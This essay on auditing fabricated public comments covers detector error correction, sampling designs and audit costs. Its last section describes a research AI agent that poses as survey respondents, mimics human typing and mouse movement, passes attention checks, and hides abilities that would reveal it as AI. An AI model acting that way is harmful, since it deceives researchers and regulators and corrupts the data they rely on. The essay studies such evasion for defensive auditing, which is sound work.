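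The evidence of automation is still strong. A campaign could have told its supporters which three questions to answer, but it is hard to believe that 90,833 people followed those instructions exactly while everyone else in the country sent 28,000 responses. The reversal in public opinion would also hold even if a good many responses were misclassified. About 27,000 accepted respondents answered the question on restrictions, and supporters outnumbered opponents by roughly 16,500. Opponents would have equaled supporters only if about 18 percent of the flagged responses had come from real people.

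The flags show much less about the 27,921 responses that DHSC accepted. If its rules caught 95 percent of all the fakes and flagged no real people, another 4,800 fakes remained, or 17 percent of the responses that officials analysed. A person paid to complete the form by hand under several names would have followed the survey flow perfectly. Officials could have checked for this by investigating a random sample of a few hundred accepted responses, if they had contact details.

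The case also provides very little evidence about AI. The Guardian called the submissions AI bots, but Maani and Gilmore don't identify the technology, and a short conventional program can tick three boxes 90,000 times. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) more accurately calls it automated interference, and presents their paper as the first peer-reviewed study to document it on this scale in a public health consultation. The data also don't show who was responsible. The researchers thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign and noted the tobacco industry's history of organising mass responses, but they found no basis for naming a sponsor.

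A DHSC spokesperson said the department's controls "worked effectively in this case". That seems right for this attack, which was crude. Maani was worried about future campaigns that are harder to catch.

### Correcting the flagged share

The number of flags is not yet an estimate of the number of fakes. Let *p* be the true inauthentic share, *f* the share of comments that the detector flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The flagged comments include a fraction *Se* of the inauthentic ones and a fraction 1 − *Sp* of the authentic ones:

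*f* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

*f* = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × *p* + 1 − *Sp*

and therefore

*p* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For a detector that has a sensitivity of 80 percent and flags 20 percent of a docket, the estimate depends heavily on the detector's specificity.

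| Specificity | Estimated inauthentic share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 85% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 0% |
| 75% | −9% |

At 95 percent, the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. At 85 percent, most of the flags come from authentic comments. The negative share in the last row means the inputs are inconsistent, because a detector that flags a quarter of authentic comments and most inauthentic ones can't flag only 20 percent of a docket. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) points out that such results at least rule out some combinations of error rates.

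Impossible estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI checker to find recommended products that weren't in a shop's catalogue. In one dataset, the checker's specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected shares were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative estimates with zero. A reader could mistake a zero for proof that no participants are fabricated, so an agency should always publish the confidence interval with it.

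The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, measures how much better the detector is than guessing. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags authentic and inauthentic comments at the same rate, in which case the flagged share contains no information about *p*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that as the denominator approaches 0, the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply.

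A detector with low sensitivity can also make the fabricated share look too small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI checker that found only about a fifth of the defects in conversations handled by automated agents. With a sensitivity of 18 to 22 percent and a specificity of 95 to 100 percent, a flagged share of 10 percent implies a true share of 29 to 56 percent. In one setting the checker flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true share.

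### Uncertainty about the error rates

Auditors have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from comments whose status they already know. If they test the detector on *a* inauthentic and *b* authentic comments, and score *n* comments from the docket, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *p*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*a* + (1 − *p*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*b* ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

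The first term is close to zero in a large docket, but the other two depend on the number of test comments, not the size of the docket. Suppose a detector scores all 100,000 comments in a docket and flags 20 percent. The auditor has estimated its sensitivity at 80 percent from 100 known fakes and its specificity at 95 percent from 100 known authentic comments. The margin of error for the estimated share of fakes is about 5 percentage points, and it would be about the same for a docket of 10 million comments.

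Edwards and colleagues give a medical example. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, or 5.3 percent. Another study had compared the test with a more accurate one and put its sensitivity at 94.1 percent and its specificity at 96.9 percent. The corrected prevalence is

(0.053 + 0.969 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.969 − 1) = 2.4 percent

with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with zero. About 80 percent of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which rested on only 32 women without HIV. One of them had tested positive. Comment auditors would have the same problem in a fairly clean docket, since nearly all the comments are authentic and a small error in specificity affects all of them.

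An auditor with limited time should therefore usually test more authentic comments than fakes. For the detector above, the best ratio of authentic comments to fakes is about 2 to 1 if the true share of fakes is 20 percent, and about 27 to 1 if it is 2 percent. The auditor doesn't know the true share in advance, but can start with a small test and then decide which kind of comment to add. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a similar adaptive method.

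The test comments also have to resemble those in the docket. An auditor could use known fakes from an old campaign, such as those in the FCC's 2017 docket, but a detector that recognises them may miss a new campaign that works differently. People who testified in person could supply authentic comments, though they may write longer and more distinctive letters than people who sign a template. Edwards and colleagues say that a lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity is perhaps the largest barrier to using the correction.

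A detector's error rates can also differ between the two sides of a docket. Suppose it flags 20 percent of comments on each side and has 80 percent sensitivity on both, but its specificity is 95 percent for opponents and 85 percent for supporters. The estimated share of fabricated comments is then 20 percent for opponents and 7.7 percent for supporters. An agency that used one pair of error rates for everyone would miss this difference, so it has to correct each side with rates measured on that side.

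### When most flags are wrong

A detector that is accurate enough to estimate a share may be useless for deciding which comments to remove. The following table shows the results for a docket of 10,000 comments when the detector has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent.

| True inauthentic share | Inauthentic comments flagged | Authentic comments flagged | Flags that are wrong |
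|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 54% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 20% |
| 81% | 6,480 | 95 | 1% |

At a true share of 1 percent, the detector flags 80 fake comments and 495 authentic ones. An agency that deleted all 575 would remove mostly authentic comments, and if it published the flagged share, it would overstate the true share almost sixfold. The correction gives 1 percent if the specificity is exactly 95 percent, but with the same 575 flags it gives 2.3 percent at a specificity of 96 percent and a negative share at 94 percent.

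At a true share of 20 percent, the flagged share is also 20 percent, even though a fifth of the flags are wrong, because the 400 authentic comments that the detector flags balance the 400 fakes that it misses. Similarly, in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the checker made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these shifted the overall rate by only 4 percentage points because most of them offset each other. This offsetting helps when estimating a rate, but it doesn't help an individual commenter who is falsely flagged.

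Requiring two signals before flagging a comment reduces false flags. Suppose two signals each have a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, and their errors are independent. A rule that requires both has a sensitivity of 64 percent and a specificity of 99.75 percent. In a sample of 10,000 comments with a true share of 1 percent, it would flag 64 fakes and about 25 authentic comments, so most flags would be right. Real signals are rarely independent, however. A platform that sends thousands of genuine form letters can produce similar text, a burst in time and a shared network address all at once.

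### Why AI-written text is a poor measure of fabrication

Early experiments showed that people couldn't reliably recognise machine-written political messages. In October 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used the language model GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to a federal website over four days, and they made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments it received. He then told officials and withdrew them. When he asked people to distinguish the GPT-2 comments from human ones, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

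The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran a larger experiment in 2020. They sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a successor to Weiss's model. Legislators answered the students' emails more often, but by less than 2 percentage points. The small difference doesn't show that legislators thought people had written the GPT-3 emails, since many offices reply to anything that looks like constituent mail.

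Both experiments used models that are now primitive, but detectors have improved too. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind, even on very short passages, while the open-source detector did much worse. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that a majority vote of five experienced users of AI writing tools misclassified only 1 of 300 articles. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so an auditor would have to measure the error rates again on current models. Error rates also depend on the texts tested. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written.

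For estimating how much of a large collection is AI-written, an auditor doesn't have to classify individual texts at all. Liang and colleagues developed a method that uses differences in word frequency. Suppose a certain word appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 11 percent of AI sentences, and in 3 percent of the sentences in a docket. If *α* is the share of AI sentences, then

0.03 = 0.11*α* + 0.01(1 − *α*), so *α* = 0.02 / 0.10 = 20 percent

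This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with the word as a detector. The word's sensitivity is only 11 percent, but the estimate can be precise because a large docket contains so many sentences. The actual method combines many words. It estimates how likely each text would be under the human and AI word frequencies, then finds the mixture of the two that best fits the whole collection. In tests on mixtures of known composition, its errors were a few percentage points at most.

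Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024, AI assisted in writing about 18 percent of the text in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and about 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases. Neither figure measures fabrication, because real customers and companies also write with AI.

The same distinction matters in a recent European case. The European Commission's 2026 consultation on tobacco rules received nearly 90,000 responses. Eunews (2026) reported that Philip Morris shops used QR codes to send customers to an online platform with dozens of suggested talking points, most of them against stricter rules. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (National Committee Against Smoking, 2026) reports that Dutch journalists found that a company tool had generated a very large share of the responses and that Philip Morris had concealed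 its role. Officials had good reason to ask who ran the tool, but a customer who scanned the code, generated a response and chose to send it made an authentic submission under the definition used here. Even a perfect AI-text detector couldn't distinguish that submission from one the company had sent in someone's name without asking.

An auditor could try to infer fabrication from AI use, but would have to know how often real commenters use AI. Suppose fabricators write 90 percent of their comments with AI and real people write 30 percent of theirs that way. A perfect AI-text detector then has a sensitivity of 90 percent for fabrication and a specificity of 70 percent. If 42 percent of the docket is AI-written, the estimated inauthentic share is

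(0.42 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 20 percent

If real people actually use AI for 40 percent of their comments, the same evidence implies a fabricated share of only 4 percent. If they use AI as often as fabricators do, AI-written text is no evidence of fabrication.

### Verifying a random part of the docket

A better approach is to measure the detector's error rates on the docket itself instead of borrowing them from another docket. The detector scores every comment, and investigators verify a random subsample, ideally by asking the named commenters. Statisticians call this two-phase estimation.

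Suppose the detector flags 28 percent of a docket of 100,000 comments. Investigators verify 600 at random and find that 120 are inauthentic. The detector flagged 96 of these and missed 24, and it also flagged 72 authentic comments. In the subsample it therefore flagged 48 comments too many, or 8 percent of the 600. Subtracting this from the flagged share for the whole docket gives

28 − 8 = 20 percent

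This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method for combining many machine predictions with a few verified results. The correction doesn't require separate estimates of the detector's sensitivity or specificity. The estimate is unbiased even with a very inaccurate detector, as long as the investigators chose the subsample at random and their verdicts are right.

In this example, the estimate would be 20 percent even without the detector, since 120 of the 600 comments are fake. The detector helps when the subsample is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose another 600 comments include 132 fakes, or 22 percent, and the detector flags 31 percent of the 600 but only 28 percent of the docket. The subsample probably contains too many suspicious comments, so the estimate should come down. Full PPI subtracts the entire 3-point difference and gives 19 percent.

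Subtracting all of it can be a mistake with a poor detector, because much of the difference may be noise. A refinement called PPI++ uses only a fraction *λ* of it:

estimate = verified share − *λ* × (flagged share of the subsample − flagged share of the docket)

When the detector has scored the whole docket, the best fraction is approximately

*λ* = *p*(*Se* − *f*) / [ *f*(1 − *f*) ]

For this detector, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 85 percent, *λ* is about 0.52, which gives an estimate of 20.5 percent. If the detector is no better than guessing, *λ* is zero and the auditor uses only the verified comments.

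*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and proves that PPI has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Its formulas give margins of error for a large docket with a true share of 20 percent, 600 verified comments and a detector with a sensitivity of 80 percent. Without a detector, the margin would be 3.2 points.

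| Specificity | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.8 points | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 85% | 4.5 points | 3.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 70% | 7.2 points | 3.9 points | 2.9 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does badly here because it uses the 600 verdicts only to estimate the detector's error rates, and makes no use of how many of the 600 comments were inauthentic. With the weaker detectors, an auditor would get a better estimate by leaving out the detector than by using this correction. With PPI++, the best detector in the table makes 600 verified comments as informative as about 1,370 verified comments without a detector. This could save a lot of money, since verification is the expensive part.

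An auditor who verifies only the flagged comments will miss every fake that the detector failed to flag. In a docket of 100,000 with the 95 percent detector, 20,000 comments are flagged and 16,000 of those are inauthentic, but another 4,000 fakes are among the 80,000 unflagged comments. The auditor can instead treat the two groups as separate strata and sample both. The most efficient division of the 600 investigations assigns most of them to unflagged comments, about 411 compared with 189 for flagged ones.

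The people who verify the comments shouldn't see the detector's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls the human labellers' answers towards the software's. Similarly, an investigator who knows the software has flagged a comment may treat an unanswered email as confirmation that the comment is fabricated. The detector would then look more accurate than it is, and its mistakes would carry over into the corrected estimate.

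A better detector doesn't narrow the worst-case range that unresolved comments leave, so the investigators still have to pursue the people who didn't answer.

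## The precision and cost of a complete audit, worked through

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 comments on a proposed rule, 60,000 against it and 40,000 for it. Unknown to the agency, 45 percent of the opposing comments and 5 percent of the supporting ones are inauthentic. Marcum and Paine write that comment totals rarely reach six figures, though two recent proposals, the grants rule and a Census Bureau proposal on residency criteria, passed 100,000.

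Removing the inauthentic comments reverses the majority. Opponents fall from 60,000 to 33,000 and supporters from 40,000 to 38,000, so supporters lead by 5,000. An agency doesn't have to follow the majority, but if it wrote that "most commenters opposed the rule," that statement would be false.

### The threshold

To find out whether the opposing majority is real, the agency only needs to know whether the inauthentic share of opposing comments is above or below a threshold, not its precise value. Suppose for now that the agency knows there are 38,000 authentic supporters. They outnumber authentic opponents if more than 22,000 of the 60,000 opposing comments, or 36.7 percent, are inauthentic.

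The audit can go wrong in two ways. It wrongly condemns the docket if it reports that the majority is reversed when opponents have at least as many authentic comments as supporters. It wrongly clears the docket if it fails to report a real reversal. The first error is worse, so the agency might allow a 5 percent chance of it and a 20 percent chance of the second.

For the 5 percent limit, the auditor reports a reversal only if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above 36.7 percent. For an 80 percent chance of getting that far, the true share has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher. The gap between 36.7 and 45 percent, 8.33 points, must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors, which gives

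*n* = 2.487² × 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.0833² = about 220 resolved cases.

The sequential test that election auditors use would do about as well. Planning for a share of 45 percent, the auditor would need about 210 resolved cases on average to reject the claim that the share is 36.7 percent or less. The auditor would be practically certain to reject it eventually, but an unlucky run could require several times as many cases. A budget normally has to cover a fixed number of cases, so the rest of the example uses the fixed sample.

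### When the other side is also uncertain

In practice, the agency doesn't know what share of supporters are inauthentic either. Each additional percentage point of inauthentic supporters raises the threshold for opponents by two-thirds of a point. If 10 percent of supporters were inauthentic instead of 5, the threshold would be 40 percent. An auditor who still tested against 36.7 percent could condemn a tied docket about 26 percent of the time, five times the intended rate.

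The auditor should instead sample both sides and estimate the supporters' lead directly. With *p*₁ for the inauthentic share among opponents and *p*₂ for the share among supporters, it is

lead = 40,000(1 − *p*₂) − 60,000(1 − *p*₁)

and its standard error is

√[ 60,000² *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + 40,000² *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

The true lead of 5,000 again has to equal 2.487 standard errors. The smallest sample that meets this requirement has 285 opponents and 83 supporters, or 368 in total. The sample includes fewer supporters because there are fewer of them and nearly all are authentic. The estimated lead would have a margin of error of about 3,900 comments, so even a successful audit would leave the size of the lead very uncertain. The formula is a little rough for the supporters because a sample of 83 would contain only about four inauthentic comments, so a cautious auditor would sample more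 supporters.

### How many emails that takes

These are resolved cases, and most people don't answer email. The following calculation assumes a 10 percent reply rate, which is higher than the Southern California air district's 3 percent and close to the rough guess for GAO's survey.

Replies also tend to come disproportionately from certain campaigns, as Kao found among the FCC's commenters. Suppose half the comments come from campaigns whose members reply 17 percent of the time, and half from campaigns with a reply rate of 3 percent. The auditor has to give each reply from the second group almost six times as much weight, which roughly doubles the variance of the estimate. This is a design effect of 2. For the opponents alone, the number of emails is then

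220 × 2 / 0.10 = 4,400

and for both sides it is 368 × 2 / 0.10, or 7,360.

The extra emails make up for the lost precision but don't reduce nonresponse bias. If real commenters are 1.2 times as likely to reply as the people named on inauthentic comments (10.8 percent compared with 9), the chance of wrongly clearing this docket rises from 20 to about 62 percent. If they are 1.5 times as likely, it rises to 96 percent. A ratio of 1.5 is plausible, because it would arise if a third of the inauthentic comments came from invented participants, who can't deny having commented, and everyone else replied equally often.

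### What checking costs

The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Municipal Initiatives* lists a charge of $3.40 to Californian cities for each petition signature checked. At that price, checking the 722 signatures in California's worked example would cost about $2,500, and checking all 24,034 would cost about $82,000.

Florida's prices are similar but cover more work. The Brevard County Supervisor of Elections' *Initiative Petition Totals* (2026) lists a price of $3.60 for each initiative petition, or $4.24 close to the deadline. The Volusia County Supervisor of Elections' *Election Information Price List* (2025) lists $3.62 for an initiative petition and 10 cents for a candidate petition. State law caps the fee for candidates, so the 10-cent price is a poor guide to the cost of the work.

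A 2025 Florida law raised the initiative fees. The campaign group Florida Decides Healthcare put its average cost at about $0.70 per petition before the law and $3.50 after it, in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Third Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Lee County's fee rose from $0.95 to $4.40. Counties now charge for comparing signatures, sending the forms to the state, and mailing each verified signer a notice with a prepaid reply envelope. The group was suing to block the fees and had good reason to stress how high they were, but the counties' own price lists support its figures. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida upheld both the notice and the fees in its *Final Order on Merits* (2026).

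Ballots are much cheaper to check. According to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), audits in Marin and Santa Cruz counties cost an average of $0.44 per ballot. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* assumes that staff need 35 seconds to pull a ballot and that, to build an accurate manifest, they can count about 1,158 ballots an hour, including setup. At those speeds, staff could pull 368 ballots in under four hours, but building a manifest for 100,000 ballots would take about 86 hours.

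Surveys are closer to what a comment auditor does. Completed postal questionnaires have often cost about $15 to $35 each, and completed telephone interviews a little over $50. Olson, Stevenson and colleagues (2024) found substantial variation between surveys in the cost per completed questionnaire, using cost records from two academic survey centres. More expensive surveys got higher response rates, particularly when the money went on incentives for respondents. A small payment might be especially useful in a comment audit, because someone who has never heard of the docket has little other reason to reply.

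Olson, Wagner and colleagues (2026) explain in their white paper *Survey Costs* why such figures are hard to compare. Some costs, such as designing the questionnaire, are fixed and others grow with the sample, but organisations disagree about which are which. An analysis of contracts for a single survey in 28 countries found wide disagreement about this. They recommend testing whether a conclusion still holds if the cost data contain plausible errors.

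### Three ways to run the audit

The first design is the email survey of 7,360 people. In the second, the auditor draws a much smaller sample and follows up with everyone in it by email, post and telephone, then checks addresses and campaign sign-up records for those who haven't answered. In the third, a detector scores the whole docket, and the auditor follows up with a random subsample to correct the detector's mistakes.

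All three designs aim for the same error rates, a 5 percent chance of wrongly condemning and a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing, on the assumption that authentic and inauthentic comments are equally easy to resolve. The other inputs are also assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to change:

- **Staff time** costs $60 an hour, including benefits and overheads.
- **Preparation** takes 100 hours in every design. This covers the list of comments, the random draw, the questions and the final report.
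- **An email reply** takes five minutes to read and record, and 10 percent of people reply.
- **Pursuit** takes an average of 1.5 hours per person, plus $10 for postage, calls and address searches. That makes $100 per person. It resolves 80 percent of cases.
- **The detector** has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent on both sides. It takes 120 hours to set up and uses $1,000 of computing.

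The $100 for manual investigation is the least certain of the prices. It is about twice the cost of a telephone interview because the auditor may have to check whether a person exists as well as ask a question.

The table also shows the effect of unbalanced replies. In the email survey, one group is twice as likely to reply as the other. In the other two designs, one group is twice as likely to stay unresolved after pursuit, which is a similar imbalance in odds. The chances of wrongly condemning are for a docket with equal numbers of authentic comments on the two sides, because this error is most likely there.

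| | Email survey | Pursued sample | Detector and pursued subsample |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 7,360 | 460 | 214 |
| Resolved cases | 736 | 368 | 171 |
| Margin of error for the opposing share | 5.8 points | 5.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Range for the opposing share if nothing is assumed about unresolved cases | 4.5–94.5% | 36–56% | 36–56% |
| Chance of wrongly condemning, balanced replies | 5% | 5% | 5% |
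| Chance of wrongly clearing, balanced replies | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of wrongly condemning, real commenters harder to resolve | 99% | 23% | 10% |
| Chance of wrongly clearing, inauthentic comments harder to resolve | over 99% | 60% | 31% |
| Staff hours | 161 | 790 | 541 |
| Cost | $9,700 | $52,000 | $35,600 |

The email survey is by far the cheapest and resolves the most cases, but it is the worst of the three. Its 5 and 20 percent error rates depend on an assumption that the auditor can't check from the replies. When the replies are unbalanced, it gives the wrong answer almost every time.

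The pursued sample is much better, but its 60 percent chance of wrongly clearing the docket is still high. Sampling 805 people instead of 460, at a cost of about $86,500, would lower the chance of this error from 20 to 5 percent with balanced replies, but only from 60 to about 42 percent with unbalanced ones.

Resolving more cases would help more, but the last ones are hard to resolve. *How Much Do Additional Mailings and Telephone Calls Contribute to Response Rates*, a study of a large survey of Medicare beneficiaries, found that extra letters worked better in some groups and extra phone calls in others. It also warned that data quality is likely to decline as that effort increases. Someone who has been called eight times may answer just to stop the calls.

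The detector does well in this comparison for two reasons. First, it makes each verified comment more informative, so the auditor can pursue 246 fewer people. That saves $24,600, and the detector costs $8,200. Second, it scores the comments that nobody can resolve, and if it flags an unusually large share of them, the correction raises the estimate. The second benefit depends on the detector being equally accurate on resolved and unresolved comments, which the auditor can't verify.

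If the detector's specificity were only 70 percent, the auditor would need 292 resolved cases instead of 171, and the saving would barely cover the cost of setting up the detector. A useless detector would add $8,200 to the cost of the pursued sample. The auditor doesn't know in advance how good the detector is, so they should test it on a small pursued sample before deciding how many more people to contact.

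### Which assumption matters most

The verdict depends most on the assumption about how much easier authentic comments are to resolve than inauthentic ones. The estimated lead disappears if authentic comments are about 1.48 times as likely to be resolved. In the email survey, a difference of about four percentage points on the opposing side is enough, with reply rates of 11.7 percent for authentic comments and 7.9 percent for inauthentic ones. In the pursued sample, it takes a difference of about 30 points, with 94 percent of authentic comments resolved and 63 percent of inauthentic ones. This larger margin is the main reason to spend money on pursuit.

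Doubling the staff time for pursuit from 1.5 to three hours per person would raise the cost of the pursued sample from $52,000 to $93,400, but it would not change the chance of a wrong decision.

The sample size depends mostly on how close the true share is to the threshold. If the other side is known, an auditor needs 1,335 resolved cases when the opposing share is 40 percent, 220 when it is 45 percent, and 87 when it is 50 percent. An agency can't know the true share before the audit, so it has to use a two-stage plan or accept that the result may be inconclusive if the two sides are nearly tied.

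An auditor can also ask how many cases have to be resolved before the verdict no longer depends on any assumption about the rest. In the worst case, the auditor counts every unresolved fake among the opponents as authentic and every unresolved authentic supporter as fake. There are 27,000 of the first and 38,000 of the second, 65,000 in total. If the auditor fails to resolve the same fraction of each, that fraction has to be below

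5,000 / 65,000 = 7.7 percent

for supporters to keep their lead. The auditor would therefore need to resolve more than 92 percent of cases, even before allowing for sampling error. The 80 percent assumed here falls well short.

### The cost of checking everything

Pursuing all 100,000 people at $100 each would cost $10 million, about 190 times as much as the pursued sample, and take 150,000 staff hours. California's petition schedule allows 30 working days for a sample and 60 for a full check. On that schedule, four people could finish the pursued sample, but a full check would need more than 300.

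The full check would remove sampling error. Even with the unbalanced replies in the table, it would find that supporters were ahead, while the pursued sample would miss this 60 percent of the time. But at the same resolution rate, the full check would leave 20,000 comments unresolved, far more than the 7.7 percent that could go unresolved without changing the verdict in the worst case. An agency with $10 million would do better to spend a small part of it resolving nearly every case in a sample of a thousand.

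A full check can be much cheaper if officials do less for each person. Smart & Safe Florida (2026), which sponsored a marijuana initiative, calculated that checking 2 million petitions at $3.37 each would cost $6.74 million. At about $3.50 each, the same kind of check would cost $350,000 for the hypothetical docket. That is still nearly seven times the cost of the pursued sample, and Florida's procedure would be a poor fit for comments because it treats silence as confirmation. According to the Orange County Supervisor of Elections' *2026 Petition Validation Mailer FAQ*, voters who receive the notice have to mail back the form only if they didn't sign the petition.

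This rule makes more sense for petitions, where officials have already matched the signature to a registered voter. In the hypothetical docket, suppose the agency mailed a notice to everyone and 10 percent of those named on inauthentic comments returned the form. The agency would remove 2,700 opposing comments and 200 supporting ones. Opponents would still appear to lead by 57,300 to 39,800, even though mailing everyone eliminates sampling error.

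## How fabricators would adapt to sampling audits

The people who fabricated comments in 2017 had no reason to expect that anyone would investigate a random sample of the comments. If agencies audited dockets regularly, fabricators would learn how the audits work and change their methods. Some likely responses have already appeared in dockets, financial audits or online surveys, while others are predictions.

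| Response | What it distorts | What helps | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent participants and control their contact details | Sensitivity, because fakes confirm themselves | Contact through an address the commenter didn't supply | Observed in part: invented names in the FCC docket, a controlled address in a financial fraud |
| Let AI agents answer the auditor | Sensitivity and the reply rate | The same, plus tests that change | Observed in surveys, predicted for comments |
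| Recruit real people who agree without reading | The meaning of the estimate | Questions about how people were recruited | Observed in surveys, as paid respondents |
| Spread fakes thinly across dockets | Precision in each docket | Pooled samples and random choice of dockets | Predicted |
| Plant fakes on the opponent's side | What the share implies about that side | Counting the side's authentic comments | Predicted |
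| Deny genuine comments | Specificity | Sworn answers and sign-up records | Denials observed among petition signers, but nobody has separated true from false |

### Fakes that confirm themselves

Audits make it riskier to use real people's names, because those people can deny the comments. Fabricators would instead invent names, as the student who filed 7.7 million comments with the FCC did. They would also set up a working email inbox for each name, so that they could confirm the comments when auditors wrote.

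Suppose an auditor emails 1,000 people named in a docket as bad as the FCC's, and 800 of them are invented. If the fabricator sends confirmations from all 800 invented people's inboxes and a tenth of the 200 real commenters confirm theirs, the auditor gets 820 confirmations and no denials. The estimated inauthentic share is zero, with a response rate of 82 percent. The worst-case range, which counts all 180 people who didn't reply as fakes, runs from 0 to 18 percent. This range misses the true share of 80 percent because it is calculated as if every answer were true.

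Financial auditors know this problem well. In 2012, regulators discovered that Russell Wasendorf, the owner of the futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, had misappropriated customers' money and forged bank statements to hide it. The firm's accounts overstated its funds by more than $215 million. Auditors normally ask the bank to confirm a firm's balances, but according to the American futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), Peregrine's auditor let the firm's staff prepare the request and choose the address. She mailed it to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled, and he forged a bank employee's signature on the reply, so the audit missed the fraud.

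He had opened that box in 2006, according to Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012). The fraud came to light after the firm's regulator forced him to accept electronic confirmation, according to the company that ran the service, cited in Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud*.

An email address typed into a comment form can be this kind of post office box. PCAOB's *AS 2310*, part of the American rules for auditing public companies, requires the auditor to select the items to confirm, send each request directly to the confirming party, and receive the answer directly. The auditor must also check that requests are properly addressed, and treat a reply from a different address as a sign that someone may have intercepted the request.

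For comments, an independent channel means an address that the commenter didn't supply for this docket. The auditor could look up the named person on an official register that existed before the docket opened, such as a voter roll, and send a letter to the address listed there. If a fabricator stole the identity, the letter reaches the real person, who can deny submitting the comment. If the fabricator invented the person, the register has no matching entry. To defeat both checks, a fabricator would have to intercept registered people's mail, which is much harder than opening email accounts.

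A commenter's absence from the register should only be a reason to investigate further, since genuine commenters may not be on it. Agencies would also need permission to use the register. Checking identity credentials at submission could establish much of this earlier, but it would make commenting harder for everyone.

The auditor can correct for false email confirmations without writing to everybody by post. If 100 people confirm by email, the auditor can pick 50 of them at random and check them again through the register. If 10 of those 50 confirmations are false, roughly a fifth of all the email confirmations are false. This is the same two-phase method that corrects a detector's mistakes, with the email survey as the detector.

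Official records can also expose a fake without any reply. Florida investigators arrested a paid petition circulator after election officials noticed that a voter named on a petition had died before the supposed signing date, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces Arrest in Constitutional Amendment Petition Fraud Investigation*).

### AI agents that answer the auditor

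Running thousands of inboxes used to take a lot of labour. Most evidence that software can now do it comes from online surveys, where researchers worry that AI agents are posing as respondents.

Westwood (2025) built such an agent and described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). One layer reads the survey page and enters answers, imitating human mouse movements, reading times and typing errors. The other is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which is given a made-up identity (age, education, income, state and so on) and keeps track of its earlier answers so that it stays consistent. Its instructions were a single prompt of about 500 words, with no guidance on particular questions.

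Westwood gave 300 of these invented people 20 attention checks each. Survey companies use these questions to catch bots and careless respondents, for example by telling people to choose a particular answer. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials. It also hid abilities that would have given it away, declining 97.7 percent of the time when Westwood asked for things that are easy for AI and hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. A typical survey cost about five cents to complete.

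To save time, Westwood collected the test answers directly from the language model rather than through a live survey page, and he didn't test whether the agent could get past email or phone verification. In *Reply to Westwood*, which PNAS rejected, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued that he had shown much less than he claimed, because an agent that passes isolated checks still has to build a believable account history on a survey platform and avoid its monitoring. They also complained that he had withheld code, although Westwood published most of it and held back only the scripts that submit answers automatically. One coauthor of the reply works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

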